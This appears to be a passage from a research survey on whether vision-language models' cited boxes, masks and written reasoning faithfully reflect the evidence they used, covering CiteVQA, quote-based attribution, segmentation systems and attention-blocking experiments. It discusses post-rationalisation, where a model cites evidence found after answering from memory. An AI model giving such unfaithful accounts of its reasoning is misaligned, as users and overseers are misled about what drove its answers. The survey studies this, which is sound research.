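Qwen3.6-Plus answers about as well as Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, but its SAA is less than a quarter of Gemini's. Ma and colleagues call a correct answer with a wrong citation an attribution hallucination. Subtracting SAA from the answer score does not give the rate of these errors, because the answer score is an average grade and SAA is a share of questions. For example, a model that earned 4 out of 5 on every answer would have an answer score of 80 but could still reach an SAA of 100.

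Image resolution explains some of the differences between models. Most open models received shrunken pages so that long documents would fit. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels per page, Qwen3-VL-235B's SAA fell from 22.5 to 11.8, while its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. But Qwen3.6-Plus received full-resolution pages, so its low SAA must have another cause.

Newer work has not extended this table. *AttriSwarm* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) used 1,175 of the questions but measured page and region overlap instead of SAA. It also added 2 to 32 irrelevant pages to a subset of CiteVQA. As the number grew, a small Qwen model cited more of the irrelevant pages and answered less accurately. To address this, the paper uses separate agents that each examine one page, and a leading agent that writes the answer from the pages they mark as relevant. The leading agent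 never receives the rejected pages, so the choice of pages constrains the answer, but the boxes drawn on those pages may not.

### Wrong evidence or a badly expressed location?

To check whether a low SAA simply meant that models draw boxes badly, Ma and colleagues sorted the failures into four groups: wrong answer, wrong page, wrong element, and a box that finds a crucial element but has imprecise edges. Imprecise edges accounted for only 1.0% to 5.0% of each model's failures. Wrong pages and wrong elements together accounted for 34.8% to 51.7%, and the rest were wrong answers. Ma and colleagues concluded that when a model answers correctly but still fails, it has usually cited the wrong evidence.

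The categories do not fully support that conclusion. "Wrong page" includes correct answers with no box. "Wrong element" includes any box on the right page that has little or no overlap with a crucial element, whatever the reason. For example, if a paragraph runs from 400 to 440 on the page's vertical scale of 0 to 1000 and the model draws its box from 450 to 490, the two don't overlap. The model may have identified the right paragraph but given the wrong coordinates.

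One of their examples looks like such a case. The user asks for the hourly rates of the technical lead and the programmer in each of a contract's five optional one-year extensions. GPT-5.4 gets all ten rates right, starting with $170 and $147, and correctly names the table as "Contract Optional Years" in Appendix A. But its box marks a different pricing table, which has $145 where the right one has $170. The model is very unlikely to have guessed ten specific rates, so it almost certainly read the right table and then gave the wrong coordinates.

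### Quotes instead of coordinates

Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, tested this explanation at Aalto University. They used 719 of CiteVQA's single-document questions whose PDFs and annotations they could verify. Six open models answered each question twice, once citing coordinates and once quoting their evidence. For the quotes, the system worked as follows:

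1. The model writes an answer and a list of supporting quotes, which it is told to copy word for word.
2. MinerU divides the document into regions, with a median of 388 per document.
3. A second model, the retriever, converts each quote and an image of each region into vectors and measures how similar they are.
4. The system assigns each quote to a different region so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It searches the whole document and ignores any page numbers the model gives.

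The models matched at most 8.1% of the crucial elements with coordinates, but between 25.9% and 46.9% with quotes. The hallucination rate, defined here as the share of correct answers that fail SAA, fell from 82–97% to 39–65%. Answer scores changed by no more than 2.3 points for five models and fell by 6.2 points for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Liu and colleagues also found that models sometimes described the location of evidence in words when asked for coordinates. Qwen3-VL-30B produced a readable box in only 33.1% of its responses. In most of the others, it answered the question and then cited a page number, section title or table name. CiteVQA's scoring gives no credit for such descriptions.

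### How much the parser and retriever contribute

The quoting system had two advantages over the coordinate boxes: it could choose only from regions with sensible edges, and it had a capable search tool. To measure the first, Liu and colleagues moved each coordinate box to the best-matching region on the page the model had named. To measure the second, they ran the retriever without the quotes, using either the question alone or the question plus the model's answer, and took as many regions as the model had cited.

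The table gives the share of crucial elements matched across all 719 questions. The ranges above differ slightly from the table because they exclude a few responses that the judge failed to score.

| Model | Coordinates | Moved to nearest region | Search by question | Search by question and answer | Quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3% | 9.8% | 27.1% | 38.4% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3% | 5.0% | 27.6% | 37.4% | 34.8% |
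| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.9% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 32.5% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8% | 22.9% | 25.8% | 40.5% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3% | 6.5% | 29.1% | 41.8% | 29.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8% | 23.5% | 27.3% | 42.8% | 44.5% |

Better box edges explain only part of the improvement, and the retriever explains much more. For Gemma-3-12B, searching with the question alone worked almost as well as searching with the model's quotes. Quotes added 18.7 points over the question-only search for Qwen3.5-27B and 17.2 for Gemma-4-31B, so these two models clearly identified evidence that they failed to locate with coordinates. For the weaker models, comparing quotes only with coordinates would greatly exaggerate how much evidence they identified but failed to locate.

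For three of the six models, adding the model's answer to the search worked better than using the quotes. Liu and colleagues see this as further evidence that the models' language carries information about location. But an answer can help a search engine find the right paragraph regardless of how the model produced it. If a model had memorized a company's revenue from its training data, the retriever could use that figure to find the matching table even if the model had never used the table.

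The quotes did contain useful information beyond the question and answer. Liu and colleagues scored each question by whichever search worked better, the one using the quotes or the one using the question plus answer. Across the six models and a trained version of one of them, this raised recall by 11.1 points over question plus answer alone. Replacing the quote search with a search by question alone raised it by only 2.4 points over the same baseline.

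MinerU also produced the regions in CiteVQA's annotations, so a correctly matched quote would tend to get a box with the same edges as the annotated one. When Liu and colleagues used a different parser, recall fell by about three to six points but remained far higher than with coordinates. The advantage of quoting therefore does not depend on using the same parser as the benchmark.

Only 15% to 40% of the quotes appeared word for word within a single region, although some of the others were real text that crossed a region boundary. The system assigns a region to every quote, even an invented one, so a reader may see a box around a paragraph that the model never quoted. Low similarity between the quote and the region's text can help flag such cases. Charts are also hard to quote. Qwen3-VL-8B's quotes matched only 9.9% of crucial figures, compared with 38.1% of crucial text elements.

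*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) instead finds the evidence from the network's internal activity, using attention heads, the components that determine how strongly each token draws on others. It identified annotated evidence better than several ways of prompting the same model, Qwen3-VL-30B, for citations. This further suggests that a model's stated citations can leave out information it has.

### Training without region labels

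Because a retriever can turn quotes into regions, Liu and colleagues were able to train a model to cite without annotated boxes. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote eight responses to each of 1,584 questions from another dataset. A judge scored the answer (a), the relevance of the retrieved regions (r) and how completely they covered the evidence (c), each from 0 to 5:

reward = (a / 5) × (r + c) / 10

A response with scores of 4, 4 and 2 gets a reward of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the answer scores zero, the reward is zero even when the evidence is good. Training used the same group-based reinforcement learning as GRIT and TreeVGR.

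After training, SAA rose from 22.4 to 33.8 and recall from 39.9% to 51.3%. The model also cited more regions per response, 4.6 instead of 2.1, and precision fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. When Liu and colleagues kept only as many citations as the untrained model had made, recall was about 31%, below the 39.9% before training. The model had learned to cite more of the relevant evidence, but not to pick a few citations more accurately. At least some of the extra citations were useful, since an independent judge rated the evidence as more relevant on questions where the trained model cited more.

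Under this reward, as under SAA, a model earns as much for finding support afterwards as for using the passage to answer.

### Learning to cite without answering better

Models can also learn to write accurate coordinates. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, created training and test data with about 296,000 questions and answers on 237,000 single-page images. To find the evidence for each answer, they masked one element at a time and measured how much harder it became for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict the answer:

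score = log(perplexity with the element masked) − log(perplexity with the full page)

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the answer's tokens. If masking a table lowers that mean from 0.8 to 0.4, perplexity doubles from 1.25 to 2.5, and the table's score is log 2, or about 0.69. De Grandis and colleagues chose the element with the highest score and discarded examples in which that score was below 0.1. For datasets without evidence labels, they also discarded examples in which the second-highest score was close to the highest.

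They then fine-tuned several models on the data. For Qwen3-VL-8B, average box F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 15% to 66% across the seven test sets, while average answer accuracy barely changed, from 60% to 59%. A poor citation score before training is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can answer.

De Grandis and colleagues also tested whether models locate evidence better when they already have the answer. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B's average box F1 was 15% when it wrote both the answer and the box, 21% when it wrote only the box, and 29% when the researchers gave it the correct answer and asked for the supporting region. The boxes were most accurate in the last case, where they had no part in producing the answer, so a model can produce good evidence boxes purely as justification. This doesn't prove that the model also does this when it produces its own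 answer, but an accurate box doesn't rule it out.

### Correct citations that the model may not have used

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for text citations. It studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and gives them to a language model with the question. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful only if the document also causally influenced the statement. If a model answers from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then looks for a document that agrees, its citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

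Researchers tested Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, on questions answered by Wikipedia. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to other documents without any supporting facts. When they ran the model again, it cited the altered document for the same phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

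These results suggest that Command R+ often chooses citations by matching words. But Wallat and colleagues go too far when they describe up to 57% of citations as post-rationalised, because that figure applies only to documents they had altered to attract a false citation. A phrase added to a relevant document may also look like real support, and adding it could change how the model reaches its answer. They acknowledge the second problem and say that ruling it out would require looking inside the model.

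CiteVQA's masking cannot show which evidence a tested model used, because most of the tested models had no part in the masking. Ma and colleagues name Gemini 3 Flash as an example of the models they used for such steps. A different model might find the same fact elsewhere in the document or remember it from training, since the PDFs are public. The check without documents used only Qwen3-VL-235B, so it cannot rule out that other models remembered the fact.

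De Grandis and colleagues masked the elements selected with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and measured the effect on a second model, InternVL2.5-8B. The reference answer became less likely in 88.9% of examples, compared with 98.8% for Qwen. On average, the effect on the second model was four times that of masking a random region of the same size. When only the selected element was visible, the answer was slightly more likely on average than with the full page. Evidence that one model needs is therefore often useful to another, at least in examples that survived the filtering. But the researchers measured the probability of the reference answer, not whether a model used the region when it wrote and cited its own answer.

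A direct test would be to change the cited evidence. Wallat and colleagues propose that if a model cites a document faithfully, altering the relevant information in that document should make the model change its statement or draw on another source. In the contract example, an experimenter could change $170 to $175 in the correct table and run GPT-5.4 again. If the answer changed to $175, the model would have used that table, even if its box still marked the wrong one. If the model boxed the edited table but still answered $170, the citation would no longer support the answer, and the experimenter would need to find out whether the old figure came from elsewhere in the document or from memory.

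## Segmentation masks as reasoning steps

When a system cites boxes in a document, they support a written answer, but a segmentation mask is usually the answer itself, and any text explains how the model chose it. For example, a user asks a system to mark "the food with high Vitamin C", and the model writes a few sentences about fruit and outlines an orange. The question is whether the text describes how the model picked the orange. A mask can also be evidence for a textual answer. If the user asks which food has the most vitamin C and the model replies "the orange" with a mask attached to the word, the question is whether those pixels led to the reply. *LISA++* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) puts masks inside conversational replies in much this way, but most published results concern masks as answers.

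### From a hidden state to a mask

*LISA* (Lai, Tian et al., 2023) introduced the task of segmenting something that the user describes only indirectly, along with ReasonSeg, a benchmark of 1,218 images with such requests.

In LISA, the language model LLaVA generates a special segmentation token, and a decoder turns the hidden state at that token into a mask. The decoder comes from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model whose encoder processes the image separately. Lai and colleagues trained the system with one loss for the text and another for the mask, so errors in the mask also adjusted the language model. They froze SAM's encoder and retrained its decoder.

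The hidden state has to identify the target, and SAM supplies most of what the system needs to find the target's edges. Two of Lai and colleagues' comparisons fit this division. When they trained the segmentation encoder from scratch instead of starting from SAM's weights, average IoU fell from 50.7% to 35.9%. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter language model with a 13-billion-parameter one, average IoU rose from 36.6% to 46.4% on long requests, but only from 37.6% to 39.9% on short ones. However, the hidden state may also carry information about the target's size or shape.

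A crisp outline from LISA is therefore mainly evidence that SAM segments well. The outline's position shows which object the system selected, but not why. Many of LISA's training replies consist of a phrase such as "Sure, it is" followed by the token, so often there is no written reasoning before the token that could have influenced the mask. An explanation written after the token cannot have influenced the mask either, because the hidden state depends only on what comes before the token.

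### What the segmentation token passes on

*Reasoning to Attend* examines what this hidden state represents. It takes the dot product of the hidden state with each image token in the language model's last layer, which gives a map of similarity across the image. For a question about the part of a deer used for defence and attracting mates, the map was brightest on the antlers and looked much like one computed from the word "antler" with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The paper concludes that the token acquires a meaning similar to the object's name.

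The paper also measures how well these maps locate the targets in ReasonSeg's test set. One measure is the overlap between the map and the correct mask. For the other, an unmodified SAM draws a new mask from points in the most and least similar parts of the map. The table compares both with the system's own mask for LISA and SESAME, a related system that also learns to recognise requests for objects that aren't in the image. Pooled IoU divides the total overlap across all images by the total area covered, so large objects count for more.

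| System and measure | Similarity map | SAM with points from the map | System's own mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B, average IoU | 32.1% | 38.2% | 47.3% |
| LISA-7B, pooled IoU | 34.1% | 30.1% | 48.4% |
| SESAME, average IoU | 32.5% | 35.9% | 30.5% |
| SESAME, pooled IoU | 36.4% | 27.0% | 30.4% |

SESAME's map matched the target better than its mask did, so its language model seems to have held location information that the decoder did not use. LISA's mask, however, was clearly better than its map. The paper's proposed system, READ, gives the decoder points from the map as well as the hidden state. This raised average IoU on the validation set from 51.2% to 59.8%, which also suggests that some location information is lost when the decoder receives only the hidden state.

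Gao, Hao and Yue (2026) similarly observed in *Reason Twice* that the final mask was often poor on complex questions, while attention from the token that prompts the segmenter still highlighted the target. *Reasoning to Attend* adds that LISA's textual explanations can be accurate even when its mask is wrong. In these systems, a bad mask is weak evidence that the language model misunderstood the request.

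### From written coordinates to a mask

*Seg-Zero* (Liu, Peng et al., 2025) replaces the hidden state with readable coordinates. Qwen2.5-VL outputs its reasoning, followed by a box and two points. A frozen segmenter, SAM2, turns the box and points into a mask.

SAM2 receives only the image and eight numbers, not the request or the reasoning. Two traces that end in the same numbers will therefore produce the same mask, however different their reasoning. An illustration of the training process comes close to this case. In response to a request for an older man in a brown coat, one trace lists the people in the picture and checks their clothing, while another is a single sentence, and both give the box [35, 60, 354, 423].

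The training doesn't check the reasoning either. A trace can earn five points: one for putting its reasoning between the right tags, one for writing the coordinates in the right format, two for an accurate box and one for accurate points. Liu and colleagues trained the model only on 9,000 images with annotated objects, without examples of written reasoning.

One trained version reasons in text before giving coordinates, and another gives coordinates immediately. On ReasonSeg, the untrained model scored 47.6%, the version without reasoning 51.3%, and the version with reasoning 53.8%, so more than half of the improvement came without written reasoning. On RefCOCOg, where requests describe the object directly, the two trained versions scored 73.2% and 73.6%. Reasoning seems to help a little with indirect requests, but comparing two separately trained models cannot show that the mask depends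 on the content of a particular reasoning trace.

SAM2 produces almost all of the outline, since the only edges the language model contributes are those of a rectangle. The advantage is that a reader can see which location the language model chose to pass to SAM2, and an experimenter can change it.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSeg-R1*, gave up some of this openness to get better masks. They argue that a box can't carry everything the model has worked out. Their system computes eight vectors from the hidden states of the reasoning and passes them, with a short noun phrase, to SAM 3, a newer segmenter. Replacing boxes with these inputs raised mean IoU from 70.5% to 75.8% across their benchmarks. The mask can now depend on much more of the reasoning, but readers can't tell from the trace which parts it depends on.

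Words can also connect a model to a segmenter. The model in Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), *Saliency-R1*, writes phrases such as "an orange kitten", and a separate segmenter finds whatever each phrase describes. To produce training examples, Li and colleagues showed Gemini each image with the correct mask and asked why the highlighted regions stood out. The model therefore first learned to reason by imitating explanations that Gemini wrote after being shown the answer.

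### Choosing among ready-made masks

GROUNDHOG reverses the order. A segmenter first proposes masks, and the system then selects some and merges them into the answer. *LLM-Seg* (2024) describes a similar design, in which SAM proposes masks from the image alone and a selection module uses the hidden state of a segmentation token to choose which to combine.

In LLM-Seg, a component that never receives the question generates all the mask proposals. Only the selection of proposals can therefore reflect reasoning about the request, not their shape. If no combination of proposals covers the target, the system will return a wrong mask even when the language model has interpreted the request correctly.

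Gao and colleagues' system uses attention to find candidate regions and SAM to draw masks for them. A multimodal model then receives the candidates with the question, reasons about them and scores each one. The highest-scoring mask becomes the answer. Unlike the language models in LISA and Seg-Zero, this model has the masks as input while it reasons, so they could influence what it writes.

### Good reasoning with bad masks, and the reverse

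In *Revisit to Segment* (Yan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL writes a box and a point for each target, and a frozen SAM2 draws the masks. Two of the paper's failure cases involve a barbell and glass windows. The language model described and located both plausibly, but the masks were incomplete, with IoUs of 39.8% and 19.1%. Anyone who judged the reasoning by the masks would conclude that the model had misunderstood the requests.

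Yan and colleagues caution that these two hand-picked examples do not prove the segmenter was at fault. A simple check would be to give SAM2 a box and a point computed from the annotated mask. If the windows still scored about 19%, the segmenter would be the problem, but a sharp rise would mean the model's coordinates were less adequate than they looked. Two other failures came from ambiguous requests. In one, it was unclear whether the target was a handrail or the whole railing, so the low score may only mean that the model and the annotator read the request differently.

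The opposite mismatch also occurs, and Zhao and colleagues argue that a correct mask does not imply correct reasoning. They compare the model's written reasoning, stated rule and mask, and show examples in which each is right or wrong independently of the others. They interpret a correct mask with wrong reasoning as a sign of shortcut learning, but their examples can't rule out that the model chose the target well and described its choice badly. They don't report how often each combination occurs.

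Their system often produces good masks without written reasoning. If SAM 3 is confident enough that it can find the target directly, the system accepts its mask and skips the language model. It did so for 97.6% of the images in a test of common living things and 99.9% in a test of transparent objects. SAM 3 alone scored higher than the full reasoning process on shadows (81.5% vs. 58.5%) but lower on skin lesions (36.3% vs. 81.5%). The lesion result shows that SAM 3 needed the other components, but it doesn't show that the text they produced was necessary.

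ReasonSeg has the same limitation as a test of reasoning. *CoT-Seg* (2026) points out that some of its requests, such as "the tennis player", require little thought. Gao and colleagues say that many questions in existing benchmarks need only common sense to work out the type of object, and then the model just has to find one. In 2023, the best version of LISA that Lai and colleagues tested reached an average IoU of about 52% on the ReasonSeg test set, and in 2026 Yan and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model reached 71.5% without extra attempts. Language models and segmenters improved in between, and training methods changed, so the higher score is weak evidence that the written reasoning has become a better account of the model's choice.

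### When a mask tells a reader more than a box

Suppose a guitar leans against an armchair, and a user asks for the object that someone could play music on. On a scale from 0 to 1000, the guitar's box is [200, 100, 600, 900] and the chair's is [180, 120, 620, 900]. The boxes overlap by 312,000 square units and together cover 351,200, so their IoU is 0.89. A reader who sees either box cannot tell which object the system chose. Masks of the visible parts share no pixels, so their IoU is 0 and the reader can tell which object was chosen. If the system writes "guitar" but masks the chair, the reader can see the mismatch.

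A mask may reflect the segmenter's selection instead of the language model's. If the language model passes on only a box containing both a guitar and a chair, the segmenter selects which object to outline. It could outline the guitar even if the language model was referring to the chair. The mask is evidence of the language model's selection only if that model also supplied something that distinguishes the objects, such as a point on the guitar, the word "guitar" or a hidden state.

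Liu and colleagues added points to Seg-Zero because one box may contain several objects, but their reward for points is loose. A point earns full credit if it lies inside the box and within 100 pixels of an annotated point, in an image 840 pixels wide. If the object is as thin as a guitar's neck, a point on a chair in the same box could qualify. Removing the points lowered the ReasonSeg score only from 53.8% to 53.6%, so either few ReasonSeg images have this problem or SAM2 usually picks the right object without a point. When a system supplies a point, it is more direct evidence than the mask of which object the language model selected.

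Masks are also better than boxes at showing how much of an object the answer includes. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, the task was to segment the part of a person that indicated their role in a festival. Most attempts included a large headdress, while the annotated target was the face. A box around the head would have left this difference unclear.

### Does the mask follow the reasoning?

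Some papers claim a direct link between a model's reasoning and the mask it produces. *CoPRS* (2025) reports a strong correlation among the reasoning, an intermediate heatmap and the final mask, and calls this an interpretable alignment. However, easy images alone could produce such a correlation.

*Can Segmentation Models Understand the World?* (2026) has stronger evidence. Its system, SegWorld, segments the part of an object that serves a purpose, such as the seat of a chair. Removing the first stage of its reasoning, which connects objects, actions and parts, reduced mask quality more than removing any other component. The paper concludes that this reasoning is "not merely explanatory text". The result suggests that the stage as a whole contributes to the masks, but it doesn't show that the mask would move to the chair's back if the reasoning were changed from "seat" to "back".

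*From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) blocks attention to the image tokens of one class of object, then uses simple classifiers to measure how well each layer still separates the classes. This tests how visual information moves through the network, not whether written reasoning guides a mask. Yan and colleagues trained a model to match a copy of itself that received extra hints. Average IoU was 66.5% when the hints were the copy's own earlier attempts, 66.1% when they were correct masks, and 51.5% when they were random masks. The random masks clearly harmed training, but the model could have learned wrong locations from them without its reasoning being involved.

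What is missing is a test that changes what the reasoning says and checks where the mask goes. Published examples seem to be rare, if there are any. Seg-Zero's design would suit it well. In a picture with an orange and a loaf of bread, the experiment could run as follows:

1. The model receives the request for food with high vitamin C and reasons up to the point where it would write coordinates.
2. The experimenter changes the reasoning so that it consistently picks the bread, and clears the stored computation.
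3. The model continues with a box and points, and SAM2 draws the mask.
4. The experimenter measures the mask's overlap with the orange and with the bread.

The last measurement matters because the edit could lower the overlap with the orange just by disrupting the model's output. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) handles this problem in text-only models by making edits with a known target answer and counting how often the answer switches to it. Here the target is the bread. A second edit that rewords the reasoning but keeps the orange as the answer would show how much the mask changes when only the wording changes.

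If the mask stayed on the orange, the reasoning might have had no effect on it, or the model might have corrected the mistake using the image and the request, which it still has. The test would be more informative on requests that the model gets wrong when it cannot reason first. In LISA, the experimenter would have to edit the text before the segmentation token, but a reply such as "Sure, it is" contains no reasoning to edit.

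To test whether a mask serves as evidence for a written answer, an experimenter could change the mask and measure the effect on the answer, much as researchers have done with swapped crops. This works only if the model receives the mask before it answers. In Gao and colleagues' selection stage, the model reasons about masks it has received, but it outputs a choice of mask instead of a written answer. Suppose the model instead had to name the food with the most vitamin C, and the experimenter gave it a mask of the bread labelled as the selected region. If it then answered "bread", the mask would have influenced the answer, though the model might only be relying on the label. Repainting the pixels inside the mask would show whether the model had used what the region contained.

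## Comparing the stated region with what the network reads from the image

Repainting the inside of a box or mask can show that an answer depends on that region, but not that it depends only on that region. Suppose a user asks whether a café is open. The model boxes the sign on the door and answers "yes", but the lit windows and the customers inside also raised its confidence. The box is accurate, and a different sign might change the answer, but the explanation is incomplete because it omits the windows and customers. This can happen in most systems because the whole image stays in the context while the model writes.

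Researchers look for what a trace leaves out by hiding parts of the image or by measuring and changing activity inside the network. They usually compare the results with regions that people annotated, so most of this work gives only indirect evidence about whether a model's own boxes are complete.

### Hiding the annotated region

*Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called contrastive region masking. A model reasons about the full image and answers a question. The researchers then black out the annotated region, ask again, and compare the two outputs with a program that scores how similar sentences are in meaning. A reasoning trace counts as disrupted if any step scores below 0.80, and an answer counts as changed if it scores below 0.90. As a control, the researchers black out a random region elsewhere. The images come from VisArgs, a dataset of pictures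 that make an argument, such as advertisements.

| Model | Answer changed, annotated region hidden | Answer changed, random region hidden | Reasoning disrupted, annotated | Reasoning disrupted, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58.8% | 26.7% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 58.0% | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 75.7% | 55.4% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.7% | 75.5% | 95.6% | 95.6% |

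Hiding the annotated region changed the answer 10 to 32 percentage points more often than hiding a random one, so the answers did depend on the annotated region. The reasoning changed equally often either way. That probably reflects the measure more than the models, because one reworded step counts as a disruption and the models sampled their reasoning with some randomness. Running the models again on the unaltered image would show how much of the change is random variation.

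The model can also treat the mask itself as evidence. In one advertisement, a boy looks at a panda with a laptop. When the panda was blacked out, the model described a large black rectangle, cited the words "Internet + TV" elsewhere in the picture, and inferred that the boy was watching television.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) blurs the relevant region instead and reports that 40% to 97% of outputs on perception benchmarks stay the same. A simple classifier attached to the model's vision encoder could still detect the blur, so the encoder's output had changed even when the answer had not. These figures differ from those of Chaturvedi and colleagues partly because a free-text answer can be scored as changed when only its wording differs.

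### Asking about one strip of the image at a time

If several regions each support the answer, hiding one of them may change nothing. *AnswerMap* (2026) avoids this by showing the model parts of the image on their own:

1. A program cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips.
2. The model receives each strip separately and answers whether the thing in question is in it.
3. The program records the probability of "yes" and multiplies the values for each row and column. If a row gets 0.9 and a column 0.8, the cell where they cross gets 0.72.

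The paper then compares the map with a point that the model gives for the same object. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the map ranked the cell containing the point above a random cell 82% of the time, or 85% with a combination of coarser grids. A map made from attention weights did so only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. On the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, the attention map reached 63%, so the below-chance result does not hold for every model.

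Agreement of this kind shows only that two ways of asking for a location give similar results. The paper also tests whether the location mattered for some other answer, by deleting the eight highest-scoring of the map's 64 cells and asking the original question again. On questions about text in photographs, deleting these cells changed 53% of previously correct answers, compared with 19% for the cells ranked highest by attention and 8% for random cells. The rest did not change, perhaps because the model had other evidence or because the deletion missed part of what it used.

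### Attention weights as evidence

Attention weights are the most obvious evidence of what a model reads, and they often point to the right region even when the answer is wrong. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that attention in a model's deep layers concentrates on the relevant evidence, and that highlighting this evidence made answers more accurate without any training. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases where attention falls on the right region but the text gives the wrong attribute. The paper calls this post-hoc rationalisation, although the model may have misread what it attended to.

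*Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (Liu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors to text tokens that give too much attention to irrelevant parts of the image. Some image tokens, known as attention sinks, attract a lot of attention whatever the question. In *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026), sinks received about 23 to 158 times as much attention as the median image token (4.5 to 7.3 bits more). On one dataset, when average attention peaked in the wrong place, the peak was on a sink in 90% to 100% of cases.

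Correcting the attention weights does not necessarily improve accuracy. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) spread the sinks' attention over the rest of the image, which raised attention on the target by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B but left accuracy flat. This is another reason to doubt that the extra attention in GRIT's traces reveals anything about its answers. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), how concentrated a model's attention was across the image had almost no correlation with whether its answer was correct, across 3,090 items and three model families.

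A few results are more favourable to attention. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) trains a component to locate visual evidence, then masks the regions it attends to most. This reduced accuracy on V* from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions reduced it only to 77.7%. The answers clearly depended on the regions with the most attention, but the test does not show whether they also depended on others.

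Individual attention heads can be more informative than an average over all of them. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) switched off 20 heads that route attention to the object in question, and in its examples the model then put its box in the wrong place. Switching off heads provides causal evidence about how a model produces a box, which a heatmap alone cannot provide.

According to *AnswerMap*, Song, Wang and colleagues found in *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (2026) that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input, and that often no single attended region is necessary. In the café example, an attention map that highlighted the sign, the windows and the customers could represent the evidence well and still fail a test that removes these regions one at a time.

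### Blocking attention to the image

A more direct way to find out whether a model is still reading the image is to prevent it from doing so. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, use attention knockout. They choose a position in the text and set all attention from later tokens to the image tokens to zero. The remaining weights are scaled up to compensate, and everything the model has already computed stays in place. The knockout loss is the resulting drop in accuracy:

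knockout loss = accuracy with access − accuracy without access

The main model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, counted coloured shapes in artificial scenes and objects in photographs. When it answered immediately, blocking the answer tokens from attending to the image did not lower its accuracy, as long as the question tokens could attend to it. When it reasoned in writing first, blocking access to the image from the start of the response lowered accuracy by 24 to 28 points on one set of artificial scenes. The drop was smaller when the block began later, and small when it began after 64 tokens.

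Whether the text already contained the necessary facts mattered more than the number of tokens. Blocking the image did no harm if the prompt listed every object's colour, but it did harm if an equally detailed list left the colours out.

Osaka and colleagues saw a similar change when the model wrote the facts itself. It first identified a quadrant of the scene, then counted the objects of one colour there. Blocking the image before the model had written the colours reduced accuracy, but blocking it afterwards did not. They also replaced the stored image information with information from a copy of the scene in which some objects had a different colour. This moved answers toward the count in the altered scene if done before the model had written the colours, but had no visible effect afterwards.

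If a model writes "two green stars" and then boxes them, it may already have most of what it needs from those pixels before it draws the box. Finding no loss in accuracy when the image is blocked after the box therefore doesn't show that the model never used the region. The written colours don't fully explain such a result either. Osaka and colleagues replayed an identical 64-token opening and then blocked the image. Accuracy fell from 87% to 81% if the question tokens had been able to read the image, and from 80% to 66% if they had not. Two traces with the same words can therefore depend on the image to different degrees.

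It is harder to cut a model off from the image once visual information has moved into the question tokens. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found that models could produce surprisingly detailed descriptions from the question tokens, with no direct access to the image tokens. A model may also use this route only because an experimenter has blocked its usual one. Salazar (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, warns that removing a component can reveal what a model could do rather than what it normally does.

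Osaka and colleagues blocked all the image tokens at once, so their results concern when a model needs the image, not which part it needs. Blocking only the tokens outside a model's box would come closer to testing completeness. But the patches exchange information with one another over many layers of the vision encoder, so a token from the café's door, inside the box, may also carry information about the windows outside it. To remove that information, the experimenter would have to cover the windows before the encoder processed the image, which brings back the problem of unusual inputs.

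### Causal tracing of image tokens

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, measure the influence of individual image tokens by restoring them one at a time. They began with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". The procedure has three runs:

1. CLIP processes the original image, which gives the score s_clean.
2. It processes a noisy copy, which gives s_corrupted.
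3. It processes the noisy copy again, but the researchers replace the internal activation of one token at one layer with its value from the first run. This gives s_patched.

The token's causal contribution is the share of the lost score that it restores:

Γ = (s_patched − s_corrupted) / (s_clean − s_corrupted)

If noise lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.20 and restoring one token raises it to 0.25, Γ is 0.5. The researchers then correlated Γ with the IoU between each token's patch and the annotated box.

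Across 100 examples, the correlation was only 0.062. It was no higher than 0.09 in any of six larger models, including versions of Qwen, LLaVA and InternVL, whether the researchers corrupted the image with noise or blur. But some tokens had a large influence. With blurred images, the most influential token in Qwen had an average Γ of 0.80. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that the most influential tokens are often outside the object in question.

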